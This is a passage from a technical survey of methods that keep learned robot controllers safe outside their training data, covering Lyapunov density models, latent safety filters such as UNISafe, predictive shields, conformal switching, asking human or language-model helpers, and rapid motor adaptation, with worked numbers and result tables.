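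In one version of the example, a robot starts at position 0 on a line and earns more reward for moving right than left. The data contain moves to the left from positions 0 to −9, a stop at −10, and moves to the right from positions 0 to 9. Each of these has a probability of 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. The remaining probability is split evenly among 100 actions at position 10, at about 0.045 per cent each.

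Suppose the planner looks ten steps ahead and accepts only actions with a probability of at least 1 per cent. It moves the robot right, because the next ten moves in that direction all meet the threshold. After one move the robot is trapped, because from position 1 onwards the data contain only moves to the right, which lead to position 10, where no action meets the threshold. A longer horizon would solve this example, but for any horizon, some dataset produces the same trap.

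A Lyapunov density model (LDM) instead gives each action a value that depends on everything that could follow:

$$G(s,a) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \dots}\; \max_{t \ge 0}\; \left[-\log P(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $P$ is the probability of a state and action in the training data. The maximum finds the rarest moment in a given future, and the minimum finds the future whose rarest moment is the least rare. In the example, moving left from 0 has a value of 3.1, the negative logarithm of 4.5 per cent, because the robot can go to −10 and stay there. Moving right has a value of 7.7. A threshold of 1 per cent corresponds to a limit of 4.6, which permits only the move to the left.

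An LDM can be learned in much the same way as a Q-function. Each update moves $G(s,a)$ towards

$$\max\left\{-\log P(s,a),\; \gamma \min_{a'} G(s',a')\right\}.$$

This rule passes back only the value of the rarest moment along a path, whereas Q-learning adds up the rewards. The name refers to Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system can stay close to a resting point.

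Kang and colleagues proved that, with an exact LDM and a deterministic environment, any action with $G(s,a) \le -\log c$ allows at least one future in which the probability never falls below $c$. A planner that respects this limit can stay within the data forever, even if it plans only a few steps ahead. The guarantee covers familiarity, not safety, and the researchers note that a learned model can be wrong even where data are plentiful.

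Learning the LDM weakens the guarantee in two ways. First, training with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which gives less weight to rare moments far in the future, loosens the limit by a factor of $\gamma^{-t}$ after $t$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 4.6 grows to 12.6 after 100 steps, and the guaranteed probability falls from 1 per cent to about 0.0003 per cent. Second, the bound multiplies the error from fitting the LDM by at least $1/(c(1-\gamma))$, here 10,000. The planner renews the guarantee by choosing again at every step. Kang and colleagues also proved a version that doesn't loosen with time, for systems where looking beyond some number of steps makes little difference.

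The experiments used the LDM to constrain a planner with a learned model on three tasks: moving a hopping robot to a target, landing a spacecraft and controlling a simulated patient's blood sugar. With the best threshold for each method, the planner earned more reward on all three tasks with the LDM than with a plain density threshold, a limit on ensemble disagreement or no constraint. Performance depended heavily on the threshold. The hopping robot fell over when the threshold was loose, reached its target when it was moderate, and stood still when it was strict.

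How freely a system can act under an LDM also depends on how the data were collected. In a simple unstable system, random actions gave dense data around small movements, but the system could remain in only a tiny region without larger corrections, which were rarer in the data. When the data came from a noisy controller that kept the system stable, most of the dense region was usable. For the delivery robot, this is another reason to record operators correcting mistakes as well as driving smoothly.

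### Steering back to familiar states

The LDM's guarantee does not help a robot that is already outside the data. *Get Back Here* (Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem with POIR, a planner designed to return the robot to the data.

POIR trains an ensemble of policies to copy expert demonstrations and an ensemble of models to predict the next state. At each step, it imagines 4,000 futures, each five steps long, using the copied policies' actions with some random variation. It scores every state in a future by

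$$r(s) = -\min_{s_e \in \mathcal{D}} \|s - s_e\|,$$

the negative distance to the nearest state $s_e$ in the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. (Two other versions use ensemble disagreement.) The robot performs the first action of the best-scoring future and then plans again.

The researchers used 200 human demonstrations for each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, then varied the arm's starting position more widely than in the demonstrations. With five times the usual variation, POIR's success rate at putting a can in a bin was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than that of the copied policies without a planner. With twenty times the variation, and after POIR's models had trained on 500,000 further steps in the new conditions, its lead was about 50 points on that task and on lifting a cube. The extra training helps because the original models learned only from expert states and are least reliable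 in the unfamiliar states from which the robot needs to return.

After failing to grasp an object, a policy trained to copy demonstrations carried on as if it were holding the object. POIR went back and tried again, although it had not been trained to do so. A likely explanation is that a raised but empty gripper is far from every state in the demonstrations, so returning to the object improves the score.

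The tests were all in simulation, with states of 10 to 14 numbers instead of camera images. Distance can also be misleading, because the nearest familiar sidewalk may be on the other side of a wall, and a plan of five steps is too short to find a way around it.

### Treating uncertainty as a failure

RIP and POIR plan everything the robot does. A safety filter instead lets another policy, or a person operating the robot remotely, perform the task, and replaces only the actions that appear dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter for robots that rely on cameras.

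UNISafe starts with a world model. This network compresses each camera image into a latent state $z$, which is a list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on recordings with labelled failures computes a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for failures such as a toppled tower.

World models can make badly wrong predictions where they lack data. In one example, a simulated car approached an obstacle that no training run had entered, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted state was familiar, so checking that state alone would have missed the error. UNISafe therefore measures the uncertainty $u$ of the whole transition, using an ensemble that predicts the next latent state from the current state and action. Like the epistemic term in the earlier example of wet leaves and a metal grating,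 $u$ is the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. In a test with the car, a filter using $u$ classified safe and unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for one based on how common the predicted latent state was.

Conformal prediction on held-out recordings sets a threshold $\epsilon$, and UNISafe then changes the safety margin to

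$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. A transition with uncertainty above the threshold now counts as a failure, however safe its predicted outcome looks. If $\ell = 0.6$, $\kappa = 1$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $u = 1.4$, for example, the new margin is −0.4.

UNISafe next learns a safety value, which apart from a discount factor satisfies

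$$V(z) = \min\left\{\tilde\ell,\; \max_a V(z')\right\}.$$

This is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can, so a negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid failure. The equation has the same structure as the one for LDMs, with the signs reversed. Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces this value and a fallback policy that chooses the safest action.

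During execution, the filter predicts the result of each action the task policy proposes. If the safety value of the result is above a small positive number, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback policy's action. If that action is also too uncertain, an extended version of the filter halts the robot.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the outcomes from 1,000 random starts.

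| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter trained with CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with variance of the predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but left more attempts unfinished. It also overrode 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 per cent for the filter without uncertainty. The version in the last row uses an uncertainty measure that mixes missing knowledge with randomness. It failed slightly less often than the standard version, but only because it left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. CQL did poorly because lowering the values of unseen actions blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe, which a filter depends on.

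Training with an uncertainty penalty was not enough either. A task policy trained this way, as in MOPO, failed 63 per cent of the time, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26 per cent. UNISafe also helped when the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The original task policy then failed in 52 per cent of attempts on its own, 49 per cent with the filter that ignores uncertainty, and 22 per cent with UNISafe.

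On a real robot arm, the team replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower fell in 8 per cent of replays with UNISafe and 82 per cent with the filter that ignores uncertainty. This shows that UNISafe can prevent known mistakes on real hardware, but replayed actions don't adapt to the filter's corrections as a working task policy's would. The arrangement of blocks was also nearly the same as in training. Seo and colleagues guarantee only a low rate of false alarms on familiar data, and they assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state.

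### Dangers that a latent filter misses

UNISafe relies on its ensemble disagreeing when the world model is wrong, but earlier examples such as black ice showed that the ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026) confirmed this problem with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on ordinary driving, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low everywhere, and the car hit an obstacle under UNISafe and the other filters they compared.

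Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. Recent errors determine a radius $q$, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that distance of its prediction $\hat z$:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le q} V(z).$$

When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors and the radius grew, and the filter steered away in time. The filter starts each run with the largest radius because there is no evidence yet that the model is accurate. After that, it becomes more cautious only once an error has occurred, so an obstacle at the edge of the zone would leave little time to react.

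*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that a fallback safety policy trained inside a world model can learn to exploit false predictions and so overestimate its own safety. To counter this, the method keeps UNISafe's penalty for uncertain transitions and adds plausible disturbances to the predicted next state.

A measure of uncertainty cannot make up for a sensor that does not detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. When the filter used both an ordinary camera and an infrared one, the robot lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, the filter failed to prevent burns 85 per cent of the time.

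### A shield with a supplied model of danger

Engineers sometimes know in advance what a robot must avoid. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, assume they are given a safety controller that specifies which actions keep the robot safe in each state. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also trains on experience simulated by a learned model of the environment.

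A basic shield lets the agent act until it proposes an unsafe action, then substitutes a safe one such as stopping. This keeps the agent safe but may leave it waiting forever in front of an obstacle. The predictive shield checks the agent's intended path several steps ahead. If the path becomes unsafe within those steps, the shield makes a temporary copy of the Q-values for nearby states and updates them by simulating moves in the model, replacing every unsafe move with a safe one. The agent then takes the safe action with the highest Q-value in the copy, apart from an occasional random choice that helps it escape loops.

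Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid and then put new obstacles across its usual path. Without a shield, the agent collided with them, and with the basic shield it stopped and never reached the goal. With the predictive shield, it got stuck in a loop when the shield checked only the next move. When the shield checked one move further, the agent found a new route, and its paths were on average 6 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Checking another move ahead reduced this to 5 per cent but raised the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per move.

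In a second test, a gate on the usual route stayed closed until the third time step. An agent retrained with the closed gate took paths 35 per cent longer than necessary because it had learned a detour. With the predictive shield, the agent's paths were 6 per cent longer than necessary because it turned back once the gate opened. The agent with the basic shield did best because it waited, although waiting would have failed if the gate had stayed closed.

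The shield guarantees that the agent never violates the safety rules, provided it starts in a safe state and the supplied safety model includes every transition that could occur. UNISafe has no such guarantee, but it can treat a hazard as dangerous without anyone having described it. For the delivery robot, a shield whose safety model covered roadworks but not ice would offer no guarantee on an icy street.

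Such a guarantee becomes restrictive when obstacles can move. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, the shield may have to rule out 25 cells by the third step of its prediction, more than half the cells in each grid used in these tests. The robot would then have few routes left, even if the obstacle never moved.

### The cost of staying near the data

Apart from the predictive shield, all these methods favour futures that resemble the training data, so they also exclude good behaviour that the data lack. If operators always took the long way round the plaza, RIP would give the direct route a low score because no operator took it. UNISafe would treat the first crossing as a failure if its uncertainty about the crossing were above the threshold. As with conservative methods, the robot might then never collect evidence that the crossing is safe.

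A filter can also reject familiar, safe actions because it cannot distinguish them from dangerous ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If a filter makes one decision per cell and must accept no unsafe action in the data, it has to reject every cell that contains one. The share of all safe actions that fall in those cells, which they call the overlap, is therefore the smallest share that the filter can reject.

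Suppose the data contain 100 safe actions in three cells. The first cell has 40 safe actions and no unsafe ones, the second has 50 safe and 1 unsafe, and the third has 10 safe and 30 unsafe. The overlap is 60 per cent because the second and third cells contain both kinds of action, and 50 of those 60 points come from the single unsafe action in the second cell. The overlap can be used to compare latent states, but it does not limit every filter, because a real filter can make finer distinctions within a cell.

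Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a navigation task with camera images. One added a safety classifier to an existing world model, another used the safety labels while training the world model, and the third trained a separate network on the labels alone. The separate network had the lowest overlap. Under the same limit on the probability of accepting an unsafe action, its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. Some of the performance lost to caution therefore comes from information missing from the latent state, and a better latent state can reduce that loss without allowing more unsafe actions.

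A better latent state would not help when the environment leaves no familiar option. If snow covers every street while the delivery robot is out, RIP's models may disagree about every plan, and every action may violate the LDM's limit. All of POIR's imagined futures may be about equally far from the demonstrations. UNISafe's fallback policy would have no familiar state to reach, so the extended filter would halt the robot. Stopping may be acceptable on a sidewalk, but a robot halfway across a road also needs a way to get out of traffic.

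## Switching to a safer policy or asking for help

A robot that finds no familiar plan can switch to a slower policy that engineers installed beforehand, or ask a remote operator or another program what to do. Either way, it needs a rule for when to hand over control, and this helps only if the replacement does better than the robot would have done alone.

### Switching after bad predictions

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) bases the switch on how wrong the robot's recent predictions have been, using a margin that adjusts with the errors. The conformal thresholds described earlier instead come from a fixed set of calibration runs and lose their guarantee when conditions change.

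At each step $t$ a predictor makes a forecast, and soon afterwards the robot measures the forecast's error. If the error is larger than the current margin $q_t$, the step counts as a miss and $\mathrm{err}_t = 1$; otherwise $\mathrm{err}_t = 0$. The margin then changes to

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of misses and $\eta$ is a step size. If both are 0.1, a miss raises the margin by 0.09 and a hit lowers it by 0.01, so the margin settles only when there are nine hits for every miss. It therefore follows the 90th percentile of recent errors, which is the conformal quantile.

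If no error exceeds $B$, the share of misses in any window of $W$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{B+\eta}{\eta W}.$$

With $B = 1$ and the settings above, the limit is 21 per cent over 100 steps and about 11 per cent over 1,000. It holds for every possible sequence of errors, so it does not require exchangeability. However, it limits misses rather than accidents, since a forecast of an imminent collision counts as a hit if the collision happens.

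To make use of the quantile, the robot has to act on it. Huang and colleagues tested two ways of doing so on a simulated highway with four lanes and 50 other cars. A predictor forecasts the danger $\hat d_t$ three steps ahead, on a scale where 1 means contact with the nearest car and 0 means that it is far away. The switching policy is

$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{if } \hat d_t + q_t \ge c,\\ \pi_{\text{fast}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

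Both policies were trained with deep Q-learning. The safe one was rewarded only for avoiding collisions, while the fast one was also rewarded for speed. Suppose $c = 0.6$, the forecast danger is 0.4 and the margin is 0.1. The car then drives fast. Two misses in a row raise the margin to 0.28, and the safe policy takes over. If the forecast stays at 0.4, the car needs nine hits before it speeds up again.

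The other design gives a single policy the forecast and the quantile as extra inputs, and the policy learns how to respond to them through reinforcement learning. All the policies trained at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s. The table shows their average driving time, in seconds, in tests that allowed higher speeds. Each drive ended with a collision or after 40 seconds.

| Policy | Up to 30 m/s | Up to 40 m/s | Up to 50 m/s |
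|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| Forecast as an input | 32.7 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| Forecast and quantile as inputs | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Switching | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |

The switching policy drove at about 24 or 25 m/s in all three tests, while the others averaged 32 to 36 m/s in the two faster ones, so some of its advantage came from driving slowly. The team also varied the threshold $c$, which gives a more informative comparison. At the same collision frequency, switching based on the quantile allowed faster driving than switching based on dropout, an ensemble or the forecast alone.

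Huang and colleagues suspect that the learned policy lagged because the quantile was always small during training, so the policy couldn't learn what to do when it was large. Adding a penalty for large quantiles didn't help, and the three versions they tried lasted 13 to 18 seconds in the 40 m/s test. More generally, a policy can't learn to respond to an alarm that never goes off during training, so someone has to write the response by hand or simulate the emergency.

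The team also tested the switching method on a real four-legged robot whose tracking camera tended to lose its position at speed. When the predicted chance of this failure plus the quantile reached 0.8, the robot cut its speed setting by a fifth. Otherwise, it raised the setting by a tenth. On three closed routes, with three runs each, the robot generally ended nearer its starting point with the quantile than without it, but usually took slightly longer. On the hardest route, at speeds far outside the training range, using the quantile also made the robot faster. The predictor gave many false alarms there, and an extra rule let the robot ignore an alarm when the quantile indicated that the predictor was unreliable.

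### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

The moving margin adjusts only after misses, so it is unsuitable if the first miss destroys the robot. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. No learning algorithm can do well here on its own.

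In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) built agents that learn to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as having pushed an object off a table, and that ask for human help only when they need it. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can rely on a mentor for help and still become self-sufficient.

Their agent starts with no knowledge, never observes its rewards and gets no resets. At any step it can ask the mentor to demonstrate an action. Its regret over $T$ steps is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, with both starting from the same state. If a delivery robot falls into a canal on its first day and can't continue, its regret includes the reward the mentor would have earned from later deliveries within those $T$ steps.

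The agent runs a default learning algorithm, which proposes an action at each step. It also keeps a list of the unfamiliar states in which it asked a mentor for help, with the mentor's action in each. If the mentor took the proposed action in a listed state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor for help, takes the mentor's action, and adds the state and action to the list. The agent also asks for help at random on a small share of steps so that the default algorithm keeps learning.

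Familiarity thus depends on the action as well as the state. If the robot proposes to cross at a junction, it does so if the mentor once crossed at a similar one. If the mentor waited at every similar junction, the robot asks again, no matter how many such junctions it has seen.

The proof assumes local generalization, which means that copying the mentor's action from a state at distance $d$ adds at most $L \times d$ to the expected irreversible damage, for some constant $L$. A mistake in a familiar state therefore adds at most $L\varepsilon$. Suppose two numbers describe the state and $T$ is a million. The prescribed $\varepsilon$ is then 0.01 and, ignoring constants and logarithms, the default algorithm makes about 10 mistakes, which together add at most $0.1L$. To achieve this, the agent asks about 100,000 questions.

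In general, if $n$ numbers describe the state, the regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

again ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero. The agent comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

How soon this happens depends heavily on $n$. After a million steps, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is about 3 per cent for $n=1$, 10 per cent for $n=2$ and 53 per cent for $n=10$. For $n=10$ it reaches 10 per cent only after $10^{22}$ steps, which would take a robot making ten decisions a second about 30 trillion years. These are worst-case bounds and a real agent might ask far less, but Plaut and colleagues describe the growth in questions as barely sublinear when $n$ is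 large. It is this fast because the agent's questions have to cover an $n$-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from an offline dataset would help a great deal.

The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) proved that in general an algorithm either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Assuming a learnable class removes this dilemma. The agent must also observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. None of the detectors described earlier is close to perfect at detecting changes in dynamics.

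### How well practical rules decide

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested simpler rules on a large scale. In their benchmark, a coordination policy decides at every step whether a novice or an expert controls the agent. It can hand control to the expert and take it back. The published version, *YRC-Bench* (2025), is named for "yield and request control". The novice has mastered its training tasks, but the test tasks are harder. The expert is available only at test time, so the coordination policy has to work with an expert it did not train with.

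Each step on which the expert acts subtracts $\alpha \bar R$ from the total reward, where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points over 100 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, leaving 40 steps to the expert subtracts 2 points. With $\alpha = 1$, leaving every step to the expert gives a total of about zero. The final score combines results across a range of values of $\alpha$.

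The 19 environments were three grid mazes, 11 Procgen video games and five tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The tests used larger grids, harder levels or unfamiliar objects. The 23 methods included asking at random, asking when the novice's confidence in its action falls below a threshold, and asking when the input is too far from the centre of the training data, as measured by an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. For comparison, the team used reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with the expert present, to train near-ideal rules that they call oracles.

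To set a threshold without access to the expert, the team trained a weakened novice and had the ordinary novice act as the expert on the training tasks. They chose the threshold that worked best for this pair and used it in the test.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence thresholds and the anomaly detector came close to the oracles in only three, two grid mazes and a climbing game. On one of the five robot-arm tasks, even the weakest oracle scored 14 per cent higher than the best practical method. On the other four, it scored at least 21 to 40 per cent higher, depending on the task.

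Confidence thresholds significantly outperformed the anomaly detector in 10 of the 19 environments. A novice can often handle a scene that looks unfamiliar, and asking an expert for help is then unnecessary.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues looked for the method's weak point by replacing one part at a time. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference except in two games. Replacing the threshold rules with rules from the oracle's training brought large gains in 10 environments. They conclude that a single threshold is too simple a rule. That may well be right, but the oracle's rules were also trained on the test tasks with the real expert, so the gains could have come from better information as well as a richer kind of rule. The team also left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weakened novice. Their way of choosing thresholds had performed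 poorly in many of those, so the results probably make it look better than it is.

In 15 environments, the oracles did better when they received the raw observations than when they had only the novice's internal signals. A network trained only to act alone apparently contains little usable information about when it needs help.

Coding agents built on language models have a similar weakness. In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that leading models scored 75 to 89 per cent when given all the information for a task, but 4 to 24 per cent when they had to detect for themselves that information was missing or ambiguous. They report that reinforcement learning can close this gap.

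The expert in YRC-Bench only acts, while AdaRIP, the 2020 variant of the RIP driving planner, also learned from its expert. In Filos and colleagues' experiments, the car queried the CARLA simulator's autopilot for a demonstration whenever the models' disagreement about a plan exceeded a threshold, and the planner used the demonstration to adapt. Each request made more scenes familiar to the planner, so a roundabout that triggered a request on one drive might not trigger one on the next.

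### A language model as the helper

Human helpers are expensive, and *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a language model. The method, ASK, measures a trained policy's total uncertainty with 100 dropout passes. If this exceeds a threshold, ASK describes the surroundings to the language model in words, includes the policy's own choice as an "autopilot" suggestion, and requests a single move. If the reply is not a valid move, the agent follows the policy's choice. Total uncertainty includes aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty, so a known risk can also trigger a request.

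The test was FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. On new 8 by 8 maps, the size used in training, the policy alone reached the goal in 79 per cent of runs. Help from a language model made almost no difference. No model raised that rate, and one with 3 billion parameters lowered it to 71 per cent.

The results changed when a policy trained on 8 by 8 maps ran on smaller ones. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal with each of three language model sizes.

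| Map | Policy alone | ASK, 14 billion | ASK, 32 billion | ASK, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0% | 7% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 by 5 | 1% | 1% | 87% | 86% |
| 6 by 6 | 0% | 1% | 69% | 75% |
| 7 by 7 | 0% | 0% | 58% | 68% |

The larger models rescued a policy that had failed almost completely. But in all these tests the uncertainty exceeded the threshold at every step, so ASK consulted the language model about every move. The results therefore show that a capable helper can take over from a failed policy, but not that the uncertainty score can identify when help is useful. Monteiro and colleagues attribute the success to combining the policy with the language model, because language models acting alone had done badly. But that comparison used the same-size maps, and the large models might have managed the smaller ones without suggestions from a policy that almost never reached the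 goal.

Two months later, a team with some of the same members tested ASK again in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026). On 8 by 8 maps, ASK reached the goal on 74 per cent of runs, against 79 per cent for the policy alone. The paper's new method, PACT, has a small language model write a whole plan instead of advising on one move. PACT checks the plan in a simulation and rejects it if it is unsafe. Otherwise, the agent follows the plan to the end unless it gets knocked off course. PACT succeeded on every run on the 8 by 8 maps and on 93 per cent of runs on slippery 6 by 6 maps, where the policy alone succeeded on 64 per cent.

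On the slippery maps, an older method called SayCan consulted its language model about as often as PACT did, on roughly 60 per cent of steps, but succeeded in only 53 per cent of runs. How the agent uses the advice therefore seems to matter more than how often it asks. However, PACT depends on a hand-written model of how moves work on the ice. With such a model and a map this small, an ordinary search algorithm could find a safe route without a language model, so the harder test will be a task where nobody can write a model of the moves by hand.

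### What a question is worth

The best threshold depends on what a question costs and what a failure costs. Let $p$ be the robot's chance of failing alone at a given score, $p_h$ the helper's chance of failing, $c$ the price of a call and $F$ the cost of a failure. Calling pays if $pF > c + p_h F$, which means

$$p > p_h + \frac{c}{F}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 road crossings. Its unfamiliarity score is low on 900 of them, and it would fail on 0.2 per cent of those. The score is medium on 80, where it would fail on 5 per cent, and high on 20, where it would fail on 40 per cent. A remote operator would fail on 0.1 per cent of crossings, whatever the score, and charges 2 dollars a call. The last three columns give the total cost in dollars for three assumed costs per failure.

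| Robot calls | Calls | Failures | Failure costs 20 | Failure costs 200 | Failure costs 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 13.8 | 276 | 2,760 | 276,000 |
| At high scores | 20 | 5.8 | **156** | 1,204 | 116,440 |
| At medium and high scores | 100 | 1.9 | 238 | **580** | 38,200 |
| Always | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2,020 | 2,200 | **22,000** |

If a failure means a squashed sandwich, the robot should call for help only at high scores. If it means a damaged robot, it should call at medium scores too, and if it could injure someone, it should call every time. The price of a call matters just as much. If a call costs 20 dollars and a failure costs 200 dollars, the ratio $c/F$ is the same as in the sandwich case, so the robot should again call only at high scores. A conformal threshold set to allow 5 per cent false alarms does not depend on either price.

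A less reliable helper also raises the threshold. If the operator failed on 3 per cent of crossings, the robot should never call at low scores, however serious a failure was, because it would do better alone. Monteiro and colleagues found this pattern when they tuned ASK's threshold for each language model on same-size maps. The best average threshold was 0.48 for the model with 72 billion parameters, but between 0.94 and 1.08 for the models with 3 to 14 billion, whose advice was worth suppressing.

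The calculation needs a failure rate for each score, and those rates come from past conditions. Some crossings with black ice still get low scores, so the robot would treat them like the 900 easy ones and not call for help, even if it now had a 50% chance of sliding into traffic.

### Late alarms and unreliable help

An alarm can come too late to help. With the settings used earlier, a detector can miss every step of a window of 12 steps or fewer and still meet the guarantee of Huang and colleagues. Even ACTI, the best detector in the earlier comparison, took about 11 steps to raise an alarm, or about 1.1 seconds at ten decisions a second. A car at 30 m/s would travel about 33 metres in that time, and further before an operator could respond.

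The helper then needs time to answer. PACT's agent waits for a plan when its uncertainty is high, and goes back to its original policy if none arrives before a time limit. Waiting is harmless on a frozen lake where nothing else moves, but dangerous on a road crossing. Going back to the original policy is also dangerous there, since that policy's uncertainty prompted the call for help.

Switching has no such delay, but it needs a policy that is still safe in the new conditions. Huang and colleagues assume an "eventually safe" fallback, meaning that if the margin stays high for long enough, the fallback's actions must bring the rate of misses below the tolerated level. Slowing down often does this, since forecasts are easier at low speed. But the cars in their simulation could not drop below 20 m/s, and both policies had trained in the same speed range. Even the switching policy crashed more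 often as the tests allowed higher speeds.

Helpers also make mistakes. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can satisfy it and still crash. A remote operator may also depend on the robot's own sensors. If a fault mirrors the camera image, the operator sees a mirrored street and may steer the wrong way without noticing. The experts in YRC-Bench did not have these problems because they were programs that had trained on the test tasks or followed hand-written rules for them.

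Danesh, Trinh and colleagues also acknowledge that they set a fixed penalty for each request for help, whereas the real burden of a request changes with time and circumstances. If snow affects a whole fleet at once and fifty robots call three operators in the same ten minutes, each call delays the others, which raises the effective penalty. The higher penalty then makes each robot call less often in the conditions where it is most likely to fail alone.

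## Adapting when the environment itself has changed

A delivery robot that is driving in snow and can't reach an operator has to change how it drives. The quickest methods leave the policy's network unchanged and use the robot's recent movements to estimate what is different. Other methods alter the network's parameters, and Ni, Jain and colleagues divide these methods into temporary updates, which need little data from the new conditions, and lasting fine-tuning, which needs much more.

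### Estimating hidden properties from recent movement

System identification means working out a machine's physical properties from how it moves. In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) do this while the policy acts, using two networks trained in simulation. The first is the policy, which chooses an action from the current state and physical parameters such as friction, whose true values the simulator supplies during training. The second network estimates those parameters from the last three steps of movement, and its estimates replace the true values after training.

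At first the combination worked badly. The estimator had trained only on runs in which the policy received the true parameters. A wrong estimate led to movements unlike any in those runs, which made the next estimate worse. The team fixed this by training the estimator on runs in which the policy used its estimates, much as DAgger does for imitation learning, and three to five rounds were enough.

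They then sent a simulated one-legged hopper along a track with a friction coefficient of 0.9 everywhere except on one ten-metre stretch. The hopper did about as well as one that received the true friction at every step, and better than one that assumed 0.9 throughout.

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed for a four-legged robot, estimates something less literal. In simulation, an encoder compresses 17 facts about the environment, including load, friction and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers, $z_t$. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. An adaptation module $\phi$ then learns to reproduce those eight numbers from the last half-second of states $x$ and actions $a$:

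$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{minimising } \|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2.$$

On the robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the policy acts 100 times a second. A heavier load and weaker motors may affect the robot's movements in similar ways, but if both require the same correction, the policy can make it without identifying the cause.

The table shows how often each method succeeded in simulation when the physical properties changed at random, about once a second on average, over slightly wider ranges than in training.

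| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| RMA given the true $z$ | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation, no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical parameters directly | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Searching for $z$ with 40,000 steps of trial runs | 41.7% |

A real robot with plastic wrapped around its feet crossed an oily patch in 90 per cent of runs. In the run the team analysed, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, the estimate changed, and the robot regained its rhythm. The estimate stayed at its new level while the ground remained slippery. The robot had no camera, so it could not react before the first slip.

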